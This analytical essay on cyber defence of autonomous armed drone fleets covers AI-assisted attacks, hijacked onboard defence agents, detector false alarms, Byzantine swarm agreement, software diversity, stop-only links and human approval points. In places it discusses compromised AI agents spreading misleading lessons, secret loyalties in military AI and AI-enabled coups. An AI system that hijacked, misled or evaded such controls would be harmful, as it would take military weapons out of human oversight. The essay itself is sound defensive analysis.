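An AI that can break into an office network threatens the parts of the example fleet that resemble one, including the manufacturer's network, the update server and the ground stations. If it reached the update server, it could send a malicious file to all 1,000 aircraft without knowing how to navigate the computers on any of them.

An AI's success on an office network is much weaker evidence that it could run an attack from inside an aircraft. A capable model needs a lot of memory and processing power, and malware that took most of an aircraft's processor would slow everything else down and reveal its presence. Kott raised the shortage of power and computing as a problem for the defence agent, but the malware would face it too. The AI could instead run on the attacker's computers and send instructions by radio, but the jamming and radio silence that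 cut off the human defenders might cut off the attacker too.

An aircraft's internal traffic is also less familiar, because it may use military data formats and the manufacturer's own software, of which an AI has probably seen few examples. Dubber and Lazar's point about standard formats therefore applies less well. This protection may not last. Kott and colleagues note that vehicle control systems are quickly moving to internet protocols. An enemy that captures an aircraft can also let an AI practise on it for months.

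For now, an AI seems more likely to help plan the attack and write the code on the ground, with only small, conventional malware ending up on the aircraft. The onboard defence agent would then face malware that can't change the attack plan during the flight. That is an easier task than the one NATO's group set itself, but the agent must still be able to recognise malware.

### A detector on a military robot

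Santoso and Finn tested this first step on a real machine in *Trusted Operations of a Military Ground Robot*. They used the GVR-BOT, which the US Army developed for research as a replica of a military ground vehicle. The Army also funded the work.

The robot ran ROS 1.0, widely used software that passes messages between a robot's programs. This version doesn't encrypt the messages and does little to check them. Santoso and Finn carried out a man-in-the-middle attack, in which an intruder gets between two parts of a system and can read or change what they send each other. Mobility Engineering Technology's *New Cyber Algorithm Shuts Down Malicious Robotic Attacks* reports that false data overwrote the robot's guidance commands and the robot stopped responding to its operator. Malware on one of the robot's computers might send similar false messages, though this attack didn't involve malware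 on the robot.

The researchers recorded the robot's network traffic during normal operation and during the attack. They cut the recordings into short stretches, turned each one into an image, and trained a type of neural network often used for image recognition to classify the images as normal traffic or attack. It was at least 99 percent accurate, with a false-positive rate of no more than 2 percent.

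The University of South Australia (2023) announced that the algorithm was "99% successful in preventing a malicious attack", which is a different claim from 99 percent accuracy. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, including correct answers about normal traffic. If 10 of 1,000 stretches of traffic contained an attack, a detector that called all 1,000 normal would be 99 percent accurate but catch no attacks. Santoso and Finn's detector clearly did much better than that, but its accuracy does not measure the share of attacks it detected.

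The detector had also learned to recognise only one attack on one robot. This helps against a known attack, but a state that has saved new malware for a war will probably try to make its traffic look different. In *A Data-Driven Cyber-Physical System Using Deep-Learning Convolutional Neural Networks*, Santoso and Finn report similarly high accuracy against a related attack, in which false data is injected into a ground vehicle. At the time of the university's announcement, they had not yet tested the method on drones, which move faster and in more complex ways.

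A simpler defence, cryptographically checking who sent each message, might have prevented the attack. The robot could then have rejected the altered messages without needing a neural network to recognise them. But many robots lack this protection. *RIPA* (2026), a study of attacks on robots controlled by language models, assumes that ROS 2, the newer version of ROS, runs without authentication or encryption, and states that this is still the common configuration.

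### Twenty false alarms for every real one

Suppose one aircraft in the example fleet of 1,000 is infected, and the fleet has a detector that catches 99 percent of infected aircraft and wrongly flags 2 percent of healthy ones. The detector will almost certainly catch the infected aircraft, but it will also flag about 20 of the 999 healthy ones, so only one of roughly 21 alarms will be real.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that an aircraft is infected once the alarm has gone off:

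P(infected | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.047

The alarm raises the chance of infection from 0.1 percent to nearly 5 percent. That is enough to justify inspecting the aircraft, though it is probably not infected.

Checking more often produces more false alarms. Santoso and Finn's network classifies short stretches of traffic, so it produces many results during a single mission. If the example detector checked each aircraft once a minute, with an independent 2 percent chance of a false alarm each time, a healthy aircraft would have only a 30 percent chance of completing an hour without one. About 700 healthy aircraft would trigger at least one false alarm. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true number would probably be lower, and engineers could require several alarms in a row before the agent acts. However, this would delay the response, and the onboard agent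 was meant to save time.

A second detector can greatly reduce false alarms if its errors are independent of the first one's. If both have the same error rates and the agent acts only when they agree, the expected number of false alarms in one round of checks drops from 20 to 0.4, and about 71 percent of the remaining alarms are real. But two detectors that read the same network traffic will often make the same mistakes.

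If malware had instead spread to 500 aircraft, the detector would flag 495 of them and 10 healthy ones, so 98 percent of the alarms would be real. Someone who could see the whole fleet could immediately distinguish the two cases by the number of alarms, which would be about 20 in a nearly clean fleet and about 500 in a half-infected one. An agent on an aircraft that is out of contact has only its own alarm, so it can't distinguish them.

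False alarms matter much more once the agent is allowed to act on them. If it shut down every aircraft it flagged, it would shut down about 20 healthy aircraft to stop one infected one. That is worthwhile only if an infected aircraft would do more than 20 times as much harm as a needless shutdown. It may well be worthwhile on the ground, where the owner only has to hold back 2 percent of the fleet for inspection. In the air, though, a shutdown could cause a crash or leave troops without cover.

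The agent's response should therefore depend on how strong the evidence is and how much harm a mistake would do. A single alarm might justify recording more data or cutting off the camera. Locking the weapons might require a second, independent sign, and shutting down the aircraft in flight would require much stronger evidence. Kott and colleagues suggest that an agent with low or moderate confidence could refer the decision to a human analyst, but this works only if an analyst is available to respond.

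An enemy can also set off the alarm deliberately. If it learns which traffic the detector reacts to, perhaps by studying a captured aircraft, it can send that traffic. The defence agent would then ground the fleet even though nothing was infected.

### The defence agent as a target

Théron and Kott expect enemy malware to attack the defence agent first. Disabling the agent would remove the main obstacle, but an attacker has even more to gain by taking control of it. Under the NATO design, the agent can see all relevant traffic and has administrator rights. It must also be able to influence every computer it protects, including those that operate the sensors and controls.

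That requirement conflicts with isolation. On DARPA's rebuilt helicopter, a hijacked camera couldn't reach the flight controls because the design gave it no channel to them. A defence agent of the kind NATO described would need channels to both the camera and the flight controls. An attacker who hijacked the agent could use those permitted channels to move between them without breaking any barrier.

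Engineers would also find it hard to protect the agent the way they protected the helicopter's most important software. The agent has to examine suspicious files and messages, so it regularly handles data that an enemy may have written to exploit it. If it uses a trained model, nobody can write a complete specification of what the model should recognise as malware. If it continues to learn, it may stop behaving as it did in tests. If all 1,000 aircraft carry the same agent, one flaw in it exposes the whole fleet.

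An attacker can also exploit the way agents share what they learn. Kott and colleagues warn that a compromised agent could pass on misleading lessons that leave the others more open to attack. For example, it might teach them that a certain kind of traffic is harmless shortly before the enemy uses it.

Several protections have been proposed. A security chip could check the agent's software at start-up, although it wouldn't detect a later attack. Three differently built agents could vote on each action, so that an attacker would have to corrupt two of them, but this would add weight and require more power and testing. The weapons could also be physically separated from anything the agent can reach.

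Designers could go further and give the agent a short list of permitted actions instead of an administrator's powers. The list might let it disconnect the camera, start a restoration from a known good copy or lock the weapons, but not unlock them, change the target list or rewrite the flight controls. A small verified component could enforce the list. The agent couldn't then make some repairs in flight. Malware that hijacked it could still take the aircraft out of action, but couldn't use the agent's powers to release a munition.

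## Which architecture best limits the damage?

A defence agent protects one aircraft at a time. How much of the fleet an attacker can take over depends less on these agents than on four choices the owner makes before a war: whether the aircraft stay in contact during flight, who can command them, how many kinds of software they run, and how often that software changes. Each choice makes some attacks harder and others easier. Public evidence is thin, so the case for each option rests largely on argument and calculations with invented numbers. Most of the practical evidence comes from Ukraine, and much of it concerns drones that people fly by hand.

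### Connected or disconnected in flight

A radio link lets the owner correct an aircraft, call it back or stop it, but it also gives an attacker a way in. Topcu and colleagues call network access a key enabler of cyberattacks on autonomous systems, and say most of these systems have it partly so that people can maintain, monitor and upgrade them remotely. If an aircraft flies with its receiver off, neither an attacker nor its owner can reach it through the command link.

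Suppose 100 aircraft from the example fleet take off, and an hour later the staff discover that the morning's update makes the recognition model label ambulances as radar vehicles. Operators can recall all the aircraft if they are connected. Otherwise, the aircraft will carry on with 600 munitions between them. Now suppose the update was fine but the enemy knows of a flaw in the radio software. Disconnected aircraft are safe from an attack through that flaw, but connected ones may not be. The owner has to choose between connected and disconnected aircraft before knowing which problem will occur.

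Long flights make disconnection riskier. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (Vignard, 2017), a paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, points out that the longer a weapon is out of contact, the more time an enemy has to find and exploit its flaws undetected. The owner may have no way to know that anything is wrong, or to repair the weapon, recall it or shut it down.

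In Ukraine, jamming often forces drone owners to do without a dependable signal. Russian jamming brought down Quantum Systems' reconnaissance drones in 2022, and both sides have looked for ways to fly through such interference. According to Tufts University, the "1001" firmware that Russian forces install on DJI drones protects them from spoofing by letting them fly without satellite navigation. Some drones trail an optical fibre instead of using radio. A jammer can't affect the fibre, but its length limits the drone's range. Euromaidan Press has reported that Lithuania sent Ukraine AI drones meant to overcome jamming.

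Vignard notes that some people see jamming as a reason to make weapons more autonomous, since an arsenal that depends on radio links may fail when it loses them. Autonomy does help a weapon complete its mission without a link, but an aircraft built to carry on without its link will do so even when malware has corrupted it. An enemy who has planted such malware could jam the link to prevent a recall.

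Disconnection is therefore easiest to justify for short flights against predictable targets. The HARM missile flies for only a few minutes, so a recall link would add little. The Harpy circles for hours, and in that time a school bus may arrive or a ceasefire may begin. If an aircraft stays up that long near civilians or friendly troops, its owner should be able to stop it.

### A link that carries only a stop command

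An owner can also choose a partial link. Nuclear weapons experts have debated this for decades, because a missile launched by mistake is the extreme case of a weapon that somebody needs to stop.

In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, Frankel (1990) proposed a radio command that would destroy a nuclear missile in flight. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union had promised to make every effort to disarm or destroy a missile launched by accident. Frankel found that the US government had never deployed the means to do so, although its test missiles carried a destruct mechanism.

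The main objection was that someone else might use the command. General Thomas Power, an early head of the US Strategic Air Command, said that anyone who knew the secrets of a recall or self-destruct mechanism could "dud" the weapon, according to Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, which takes the remark from a book by Eric Schlosser.

Frankel tried to answer this objection by proposing that the stop command be a random 32-bit code, with about 4.3 billion possible values. If the missile accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy would have about a 1 in 43 million chance of guessing the code. The owner would change it regularly, and an old code would give no clue to the next. Frankel took spies more seriously than guessing, and warned that storing many codes in one place would let one theft compromise a large part of the arsenal. He suggested storing the codes in separate groups,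 or splitting each code between several centres.

His last safeguard was a second command, the disable code, which would permanently switch off the destruct mechanism. In peacetime and during a crisis, when a mistaken launch is the main worry, the mechanism would stay on. After making a final decision to attack, the owner could send the disable code, which would make a stolen stop command useless.

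A stop-only link would suit the example aircraft. A receiver that accepts only a number of fixed length needs very little software, so engineers could realistically verify all of it. If the receiver were connected only to the weapon lock, an attacker who stole the code could disarm an aircraft but not redirect it. Each aircraft would need its own code, because anyone who stole a shared code could disarm all 1,000.

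The disable code suits a drone less well than a nuclear missile. A decision to launch a nuclear missile is final, but a drone may search for hours while the situation below it changes. An owner who sends the code can no longer stop the drone for the rest of the flight.

A jammer can also block a stop command. Designers could instead make an aircraft lock its weapons unless it keeps receiving permission to continue, but then the same jammer could disarm the whole fleet. The owner has to decide whether it is worse for a jammed aircraft to keep its weapons or to lose them, which depends on who is on the ground below.

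An onboard self-destruct rule needs no radio command. The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves* describes a US Navy request for research on missiles that could decide on their own to self-destruct. One of the ten problems it lists is how jammed or spoofed satellite navigation would affect the guidance system. A missile that calculated a false position might destroy itself while on course.

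### Central or distributed command

With central command, one headquarters can coordinate every aircraft, see whether alarms are isolated or widespread, and recall the fleet with a single order. An attacker who takes over that headquarters gains the same powers. Defense One (2015) argues that cyber vulnerabilities have worse consequences in autonomous weapons, because an enemy could take control of the weapons, whereas a modern fighter might only be grounded.

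Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, an essay by a former naval officer, describes a US Navy plan from the 1950s to put one large computer on a single ship, which would broadcast to the rest of the squadron. The Navy judged this too vulnerable and put an independent computer on every ship instead. The essay argues that a single military cloud would repeat the mistake in the original plan.

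A possible example from Ukraine is the 2024 attack on the servers behind Russia's modified drone software. Kyiv Post reported Ukrainian military intelligence's claim that the attack left Russian forces without access to their drones. But Euromaidan Press, citing a Forbes article about what is presumably the same attack, credits a volunteer group called the IT Army of Ukraine and says the attack only slowed updates temporarily. It is therefore unclear whether the drones needed the servers to fly or only to receive new software.

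Distributed command gives each ground station its own group of aircraft. If ten stations split a fleet of 1,000 equally, an attacker who takes over one station gains 100 aircraft instead of the whole fleet. But the defender has to protect ten stations, and if each independently has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 9.6 percent. Recalling the fleet also takes longer because the order has to reach every station.

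An owner can keep central command but require several people to approve the most dangerous orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report about how a few people might use AI to seize a country, recommends that no individual be able to direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials or need several senior approvals. Frankel proposed a similar arrangement for his codes, in which each code would be split into *m* pieces and any *n* of them could reconstruct it.

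Suppose changing the example fleet's target list requires any three of five officers' keys. If each key has an independent 1 percent chance of theft, the chance that an enemy gets three is about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. If each officer also has an independent 10 percent chance of being out of contact, at least three will still be available 99 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a single officer. The protection against theft is weaker if all five keys are on the same model of computer, because one flaw might expose them all.

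Stopping an attack should need fewer approvals than starting one. A station commander who sees an aircraft approach a hospital shouldn't need two colleagues' approval to stop it. But if one person can stop every aircraft, an attacker who steals that person's key can stop the whole fleet, so each commander should probably be able to stop only the aircraft in their own group.

### How many traitors can a swarm withstand?

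Designers can distribute command further, to the aircraft themselves. Suppose ten aircraft search for the radar as a swarm and have to agree on which vehicle to attack. Malware in one aircraft could send some of the others a message to attack and the rest a message to return to base.

The computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease compared this problem to that of generals in a Byzantine army who must agree on a plan by messenger, even though some of them are traitors. A system is Byzantine fault tolerant if its loyal members can reach the same decision whatever the traitors send.

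Three aircraft can't reliably agree on an order if one is compromised and their messages are unsigned. Suppose aircraft A gives the orders, and B and C compare what they received. If A is compromised, it can tell B to attack and C to return, and C accurately reports "return" to B. If C is compromised, A tells both to attack, but C can falsely report "return". B receives the same messages in both cases, so it can't tell which aircraft is compromised. A fourth aircraft provides another report, so the uncompromised aircraft can settle on an order by majority.

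In general, agreement without signed messages needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to withstand *f* traitors, so ten aircraft can withstand three. One way to see why is that three traitors might send nothing, so the swarm must be able to decide from seven replies. But the three silent aircraft might instead be loyal ones whose radios the enemy has jammed. Three of the seven replies could then be false, and the four from loyal aircraft would still outnumber them. With nine aircraft, the swarm would have to decide from six replies, which could split evenly between true and false.

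Digital signatures help because C can then prove what A told it. If messages always arrive within a known time, a swarm with signatures can withstand many more traitors. But jamming may delay messages, and a swarm that must tolerate delays of unknown length still needs 3*f* + 1 members to withstand *f* traitors, even with signatures.

The formula is useful only if the owner has good reason to expect no more than *f* traitors. If each of the ten aircraft independently has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, four or more will be compromised about once in 500,000 missions. If all ten run the same software and the enemy has a 1 percent chance of getting into it, there is a 1 percent chance that all ten will be compromised. That makes failure about 5,000 times as likely. Adding more aircraft with the same software doesn't help, because the same attack would compromise them too.

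Byzantine fault tolerance guarantees only that the uncompromised aircraft agree, not that their decision is correct. If malware in the ground station sends the whole swarm the same false target, the uncompromised aircraft will agree to attack it. A compromised aircraft can also drop its own munitions without the others' agreement, unless a separate lock prevents it.

### Uniform or diverse software

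Software diversity is the obvious way to limit the number of compromised aircraft. Suppose all 1,000 aircraft in the example fleet run the same software stack (the full set of programs on an aircraft), which has a 1 percent chance of compromise in a given year. The expected loss is 10 aircraft a year, but on average the owner loses none in 99 years out of 100 and all 1,000 in the other.

Suppose the owner divides the fleet between four independent stacks, with 250 aircraft on each. The same engineers have four stacks to check, so each has a 2 percent chance of compromise. The expected loss doubles to 20 aircraft, and the chance of losing at least one group rises to 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8 percent. But the chance of losing all four is 0.02⁴, about 1 in 6 million.

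This protection disappears if all four stacks receive their updates from one server. If that server has a 0.5 percent chance of being compromised, and whoever controls it can infect any aircraft, the chance of losing the whole fleet is at least 0.5 percent, however different the stacks are. Using a separate server for each stack removes this minimum.

| Arrangement | Expected loss | Chance of any loss | Chance of losing at least half | Chance of losing all |
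|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stack, ignoring the server | 10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Four stacks, ignoring the server | 20 | 7.8% | 0.23% | 1 in 6 million |
| One stack, one server | 15 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Four stacks, one shared server | 25 | 8.2% | 0.73% | 0.5% |
| Four stacks, four servers | 25 | 9.6% | 0.36% | 1 in 2.6 million |

The last two rows have the same expected loss, but separate servers make it very unlikely that all the damage happens at once.

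The value of diversity depends on which loss matters most. Four stacks are far better if the owner needs some aircraft to survive to repel an invasion, but they may be worse if the worst outcome is any large group of hijacked aircraft attacking a city. With four stacks, the chance that an enemy gets at least 250 aircraft, with 1,500 munitions, rises from 1 percent to 7.8 percent, even without counting the server. Forethought observes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so a quarter of a force can do enormous harm.

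More money can remove some of the disadvantage. If the owner pays for four full engineering teams, and each reduces its stack's risk to 1 percent, the expected loss returns to 10 aircraft and the chance of losing any aircraft is 3.9 percent.

Real stacks are less independent than the calculation assumes. In a 1980s experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. The experiment concerned accidental errors, but attackers look for such errors too. Separate teams also use the same open-source components. Vignard cites Heartbleed, a flaw that went undiscovered for nearly two and a half years in many of the world's computer systems. If the four stacks share one component with a 0.1 percent chance of compromise, that component alone makes the chance of total loss at least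 0.1 percent.

Diversity also helps the swarm. If its ten aircraft run four stacks in groups of three, three, two and two, an attacker who compromises any one stack creates at most three traitors, which the swarm can withstand. Three stacks wouldn't be enough, because one group would have at least four members. Under the formula, traitors must make up less than a third of the swarm, so a swarm of any size needs at least four stacks to survive the compromise of one.

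The aircraft still have to work together, and diversity makes this harder to ensure. Vignard warns that systems from different suppliers may interact in unexpected ways, and may even fire on their own side, and that testing for this is difficult, slow and costly. Programs can interact badly even when each follows its own rules correctly. Two booksellers once used software that set each one's price in response to the other's, and a textbook that normally cost less than $40 reached more than $23 million before anybody noticed.

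Four stacks form six pairs that engineers must test together. If each stack has two versions in service, the eight versions form 28 pairs. A small force with few engineers may be safer with one stack that it can check thoroughly. Diversity is worth more to a large force that could keep fighting with three quarters of its aircraft.

### Several suppliers, and some old equipment

Buying from several independent suppliers is the usual way to get different software. Forethought recommends that militaries develop AI systems with help from several independent AI projects. Its main concern is secret loyalties, which are hidden instructions that make a system serve one person or group, perhaps the head of the company that built it. It also warns that if a government relied on one project for everything, any cyber vulnerability in that project's systems would affect every system in use, including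 weapons. With several projects of similar ability, one company's AI could monitor another's.

This argument is about AI far more capable than today's, and Forethought offers no test of it. The reasoning is stronger for ordinary drones because it doesn't depend on future technology. When the Bundeswehr grounded its Quantum Systems drones, any drones it had from another manufacturer could have kept flying, provided they shared no suspect software.

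A second supplier also helps against attacks that only delay production, like the one hackers claimed against the Russian drone maker Gaskar in 2025. The company said its facilities were still working, according to The Record, and outsiders couldn't verify either account.

Using several suppliers also gives an enemy several networks to break into, some of them probably poorly defended. Forethought acknowledges that putting all AI development in one project could improve security against foreign hackers. The suppliers may also be less independent than they look. If four drone makers all buy CubePilot autopilots, their drones have a common weakness. A contract for diverse drones should therefore require a list of their components.

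Old equipment may add more diversity than equipment from another modern supplier, because it shares so little with the new fleet. Dakota Digital Academy wants the US military to slow the retirement of mature stand-alone systems and to restore some that it has abandoned, such as older radio navigation. One example is the "Get-Home Box", which lets a ship's crew bypass the advanced electronics when they fail and steer with simple electromechanical signals. It gives the ship limited propulsion and the ability to return to base, and malware in the main computers could not interfere with it.

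An uncrewed aircraft has nobody aboard to operate a manual backup, so its backup would have to be automatic, perhaps a separate circuit that locks the weapons and flies a fixed heading home. The owner could also keep some artillery or older crewed aircraft that can attack a radar without the fleet's software. Fifty old aircraft couldn't replace 1,000 new ones, but an enemy who disabled the entire fleet would still have to defend against them.

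According to the essay, this approach might cost more, because old equipment needs spare parts, mechanics and its own training. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars and had to revive the skill when it reversed the decision 15 years later. For many ship systems, the essay concedes, it is no longer practical to restore the knowledge crews would need to run them by hand. Old equipment may also be unable to exchange data with new equipment, which protects it from malware but makes it harder to use in the same battle without hitting friendly forces.

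Keeping old equipment therefore makes most sense for a few functions an armed force can't do without, such as finding its position, passing orders and getting home. The case for it rests on experience, and the essay gives no figures for its cost or how much of a force it would save.

### Frequently updated or frozen

Freezing a weapon's software means accepting no updates after the weapon enters service. A compromised update server then can't affect the weapon, and engineers have to test or verify the software only once. But any flaws in the software at that point are never repaired, and the enemy has years to find them. By comparison, an estimate cited by Vignard puts the average time before somebody discovers and repairs a software flaw at ten months.

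The enemy also changes its methods. The Russian "1001" firmware had gone through more than 40 versions in two years by March 2025, about one every two and a half weeks, according to Euromaidan Press, citing Forbes. Tufts University later gave the latest version as 53. Its developers were adding support for new DJI models and features for surviving in combat. A force that updated its software once a year would struggle to keep up with an opponent that changed its jamming every month.

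Frequent updates also create risk. The Forbes article notes that each new version may introduce new flaws, and the 2025 break-in at the servers that distribute the Russian firmware suggests that attackers see the update route as a target. Tufts says that nobody can remove the modified firmware once it is on a drone, so recovery might have been hard if the attackers had sent out a malicious version. An owner that updates often therefore needs a tested way to return to an earlier version.

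A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the best update rate is usually somewhere between the extremes. Suppose each update has a 0.1 percent chance of introducing malware or a serious new flaw. The enemy learns of four existing flaws a year, and each flaw has a 1 percent chance of causing a compromise for every month it stays open. With one update a year, a flaw waits six months on average, and the total risk is about 24 percent a year. With monthly updates, the risk falls to about 3 percent. With weekly updates, it rises to nearly 6 percent, because the danger from 52 updates outweighs the benefit of faster repairs. The pattern holds as long as both updating and waiting carry some risk.

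The calculation leaves out the time and effort needed to test each update. Topcu and colleagues ask when an update should require the owner to certify a system again or retrain its operators, but they don't answer the question. If every update to the example fleet took two months to test, monthly updates would be possible only if the tests overlapped.

Owners can make updates less dangerous by releasing them in stages. If the example fleet sends each new version to 50 aircraft and waits a week before updating the rest, malware that acts immediately will affect 5 percent of the fleet. Staging also lowers the minimum risk of total loss that a shared server creates, provided that an intruder on the server can't skip the waiting period. It doesn't protect against malware set to activate months later, and it delays urgent repairs to the other 950 aircraft.

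An owner can also update different parts of an aircraft at different rates. The weapon lock and the receiver for the stop command do simple jobs that hardly change, so engineers can verify them, freeze them and require physical access to alter them. The radio and navigation software need more frequent updates to keep pace with enemy jamming. Single-use munitions that sit in a sealed container until launch are good candidates for freezing all the software, if their task is simple and the enemy can't easily change what they look for.

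The target-recognition model is the hardest part to classify as fixed or updatable. An enemy can repaint its vehicles in a weekend, so a fixed model may soon miss them or mistake other objects for them. But if the owner can replace the model on 1,000 aircraft overnight, an attacker who gets into the update process can do the same. The model needs frequent updates and slow, careful checks, but there may not be time for both during a war.

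## Why keep humans at key decision points?

Signatures, isolation and staged updates make malware less likely to reach the software that picks targets, but none of them rules it out. At a human decision point, the system must stop until a person approves the next step. This can limit the harm even from undetected malware, because the person judges the proposed action and doesn't need to know what is in the software.

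Scharre makes a detailed case for this as part of a wider argument about weapons that fail for any reason.

### Scharre's argument

Scharre starts from the claim that complex systems will sometimes fail, especially when an enemy is trying to make them fail. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident". When the parts of a complex system affect one another quickly, small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw. Such accidents are rare, but with enough use they are bound to happen.

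Large programs are likely to contain errors even after rigorous testing. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest of these rates would leave about 2,000 errors. Even a weapon that rarely errs can make many mistakes if it is used often enough. If it misidentified one friendly aircraft in 10,000, it would make about 100 such mistakes in a million encounters. The case is weaker for smaller programs. Scharre notes that NASA got the errors in the space shuttle's 500,000 lines down to zero, though this took a great deal of labour.

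Scharre's next premise concerns damage potential, the harm done before a person can step in. This depends on the inherent hazard, meaning what the weapon does and where, and on the time between the failure and the correction. It also depends on how fast the weapon attacks, how many munitions it carries and how far it can travel. A corrupted Harpy can hit one wrong target, and a corrupted aircraft from the example fleet can hit six. Since identical weapons may fail together, Scharre wants militaries to add up the damage potential of all weapons of the same type in operation. For 100 of the example aircraft in the air, the total is 600 munitions.

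Requiring approval before each strike helps the operator correct problems sooner, because each approval is a chance to notice that something is wrong before the next strike. If nobody can supervise the weapon, that chance may not come until it lands.

Scharre concludes that a person can act as a fail-safe, limiting the harm even without preventing the first error. He compares the operator to the circuit breakers on stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall too fast and can stop one fall from causing another.

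If malware has corrupted a recognition model, the model will make one mistake after another, and a person has to be in a position to stop it. This argument doesn't depend on people being better than machines at recognising targets, since a good model may well make fewer mistakes than a tired operator.

The premise about time is the easiest to attack, because approval helps only if the operator notices the problem, and that can take a long time. In one of Scharre's own examples, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, staff in a control room with some 2,000 alarms took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open. But they had to find the fault to fix it, whereas an operator who doubts a target can refuse approval without knowing whether malware, a spoofed signal or a dirty lens caused the problem.

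### Two aircraft shot down by their own side

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot, an American air defence system, destroyed two friendly aircraft. Neither case involved malware, but malware that mislabelled targets would put operators in much the same position.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March (early on 23 March, local time). The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. Its criteria covered missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The Tornado also didn't reply to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The inquiry concluded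 that its equipment for replying had a fault the aircrew didn't know about.

The Patriot was waiting for a person's approval, according to Scharre, and the operator gave it. Both airmen died.

The operators had about one minute to decide, and they approved a wrong target. They were doing what the Army had trained them to do, which was to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They also lacked a full picture of the airspace because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The American investigation found that they had followed their procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004).

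Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s, and the Army later asked his laboratory to study the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They put the launchers on standby, so a battery in automatic mode couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

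On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot. Hawley believes that, with no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's own seeker found the aircraft.

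The commanders had created a human decision point, but the officer who used it either didn't know or had forgotten that "ready" meant "fire". An approval step gives little protection if the person giving approval doesn't understand what it will do.

Scharre thinks the two cases support him because people stopped the errors from turning into mass fratricide. A Patriot that nobody could halt might have kept mistaking friendly aircraft for missiles. This is plausible, since the conditions for further shootdowns were still there the day after the Tornado was lost, when an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to him. But there is no way to test what an unsupervised Patriot would have done in the same war.

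The human fail-safe also worked slowly. The commanders' first correction did not prevent a second shootdown about ten days later. The launches ended after the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. By then, two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war had hit friendly aircraft. The cases are good evidence that people can end a series of errors, but they give little reason to expect an operator at a screen to catch the first or second one.

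### Stanislav Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty, and Soviet doctrine required him to report the attack to his superiors. Instead, he correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

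Scharre described Petrov's reasoning on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Petrov knew that the satellite system was new and that new technology often fails. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also called the ground radar operators, who saw nothing. Even then, he put the chance of a real attack at about 50 percent.

In the same interview, the host, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that a modern language model might have reached Petrov's conclusion, since it can weigh the stakes and judge whether a five-missile attack is plausible. She may be right, and a second AI from another supplier could be a useful check on the first. But an enemy may find a way to corrupt the second AI too, particularly if it takes its data from the same computers. Petrov was useful because he could doubt the warning system and ask somebody who didn't depend on it.

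Petrov's case supports Scharre's argument less strongly than its fame suggests. He couldn't launch anything himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done with a report of an attack. The story is famous because he guessed correctly, and another officer who also thought the odds were even might have followed doctrine. Deciding whether an alarm at a warning centre is false is also not much like deciding whether to approve a drone strike.

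A 1979 false alarm in the United States is a little closer to a malware attack. Somebody left a training tape in a computer at the US military's air defence headquarters, and the computer displayed false data that looked real, as malware might make it do. Officers at first believed that a Soviet attack was under way. Early-warning radars showed that no missiles were coming, which the officers could not have learned by studying the same screen more closely.

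### How many wrongful strikes can approval prevent?

Suppose malware makes one of the example aircraft propose only wrong targets. Each of its six munitions needs the operator's approval, and the operator halts the aircraft the first time she refuses. If she wrongly approves each request with probability *p*, the expected number of wrongful strikes is

*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + *p*⁴ + *p*⁵ + *p*⁶

The first term is the chance that she approves the first request, the second is the chance that she approves the first two, and so on. If *p* is 30 percent, the expected number of wrongful strikes is about 0.4, and if *p* is 90 percent, it is about 4.2. If the malware can bypass the approval step, the aircraft makes six wrongful strikes whatever *p* is.

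Much of the benefit comes from halting the aircraft. If the operator only rejected the bad target and let the aircraft propose another, the expected number would be 6*p*.

| Chance of wrongly approving each request | Wrongful strikes if the first refusal halts the aircraft | Wrongful strikes if it carries on |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Malware bypasses approval | 6 | 6 |

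If every refusal by the operator ends the mission, an uninfected aircraft will miss some valid strikes. An operator who mistakenly refuses 5 percent of correct targets will reduce the average from six strikes to about five. Most commanders would probably accept that loss, but they might not accept the larger loss from an operator who refuses a third of correct targets.

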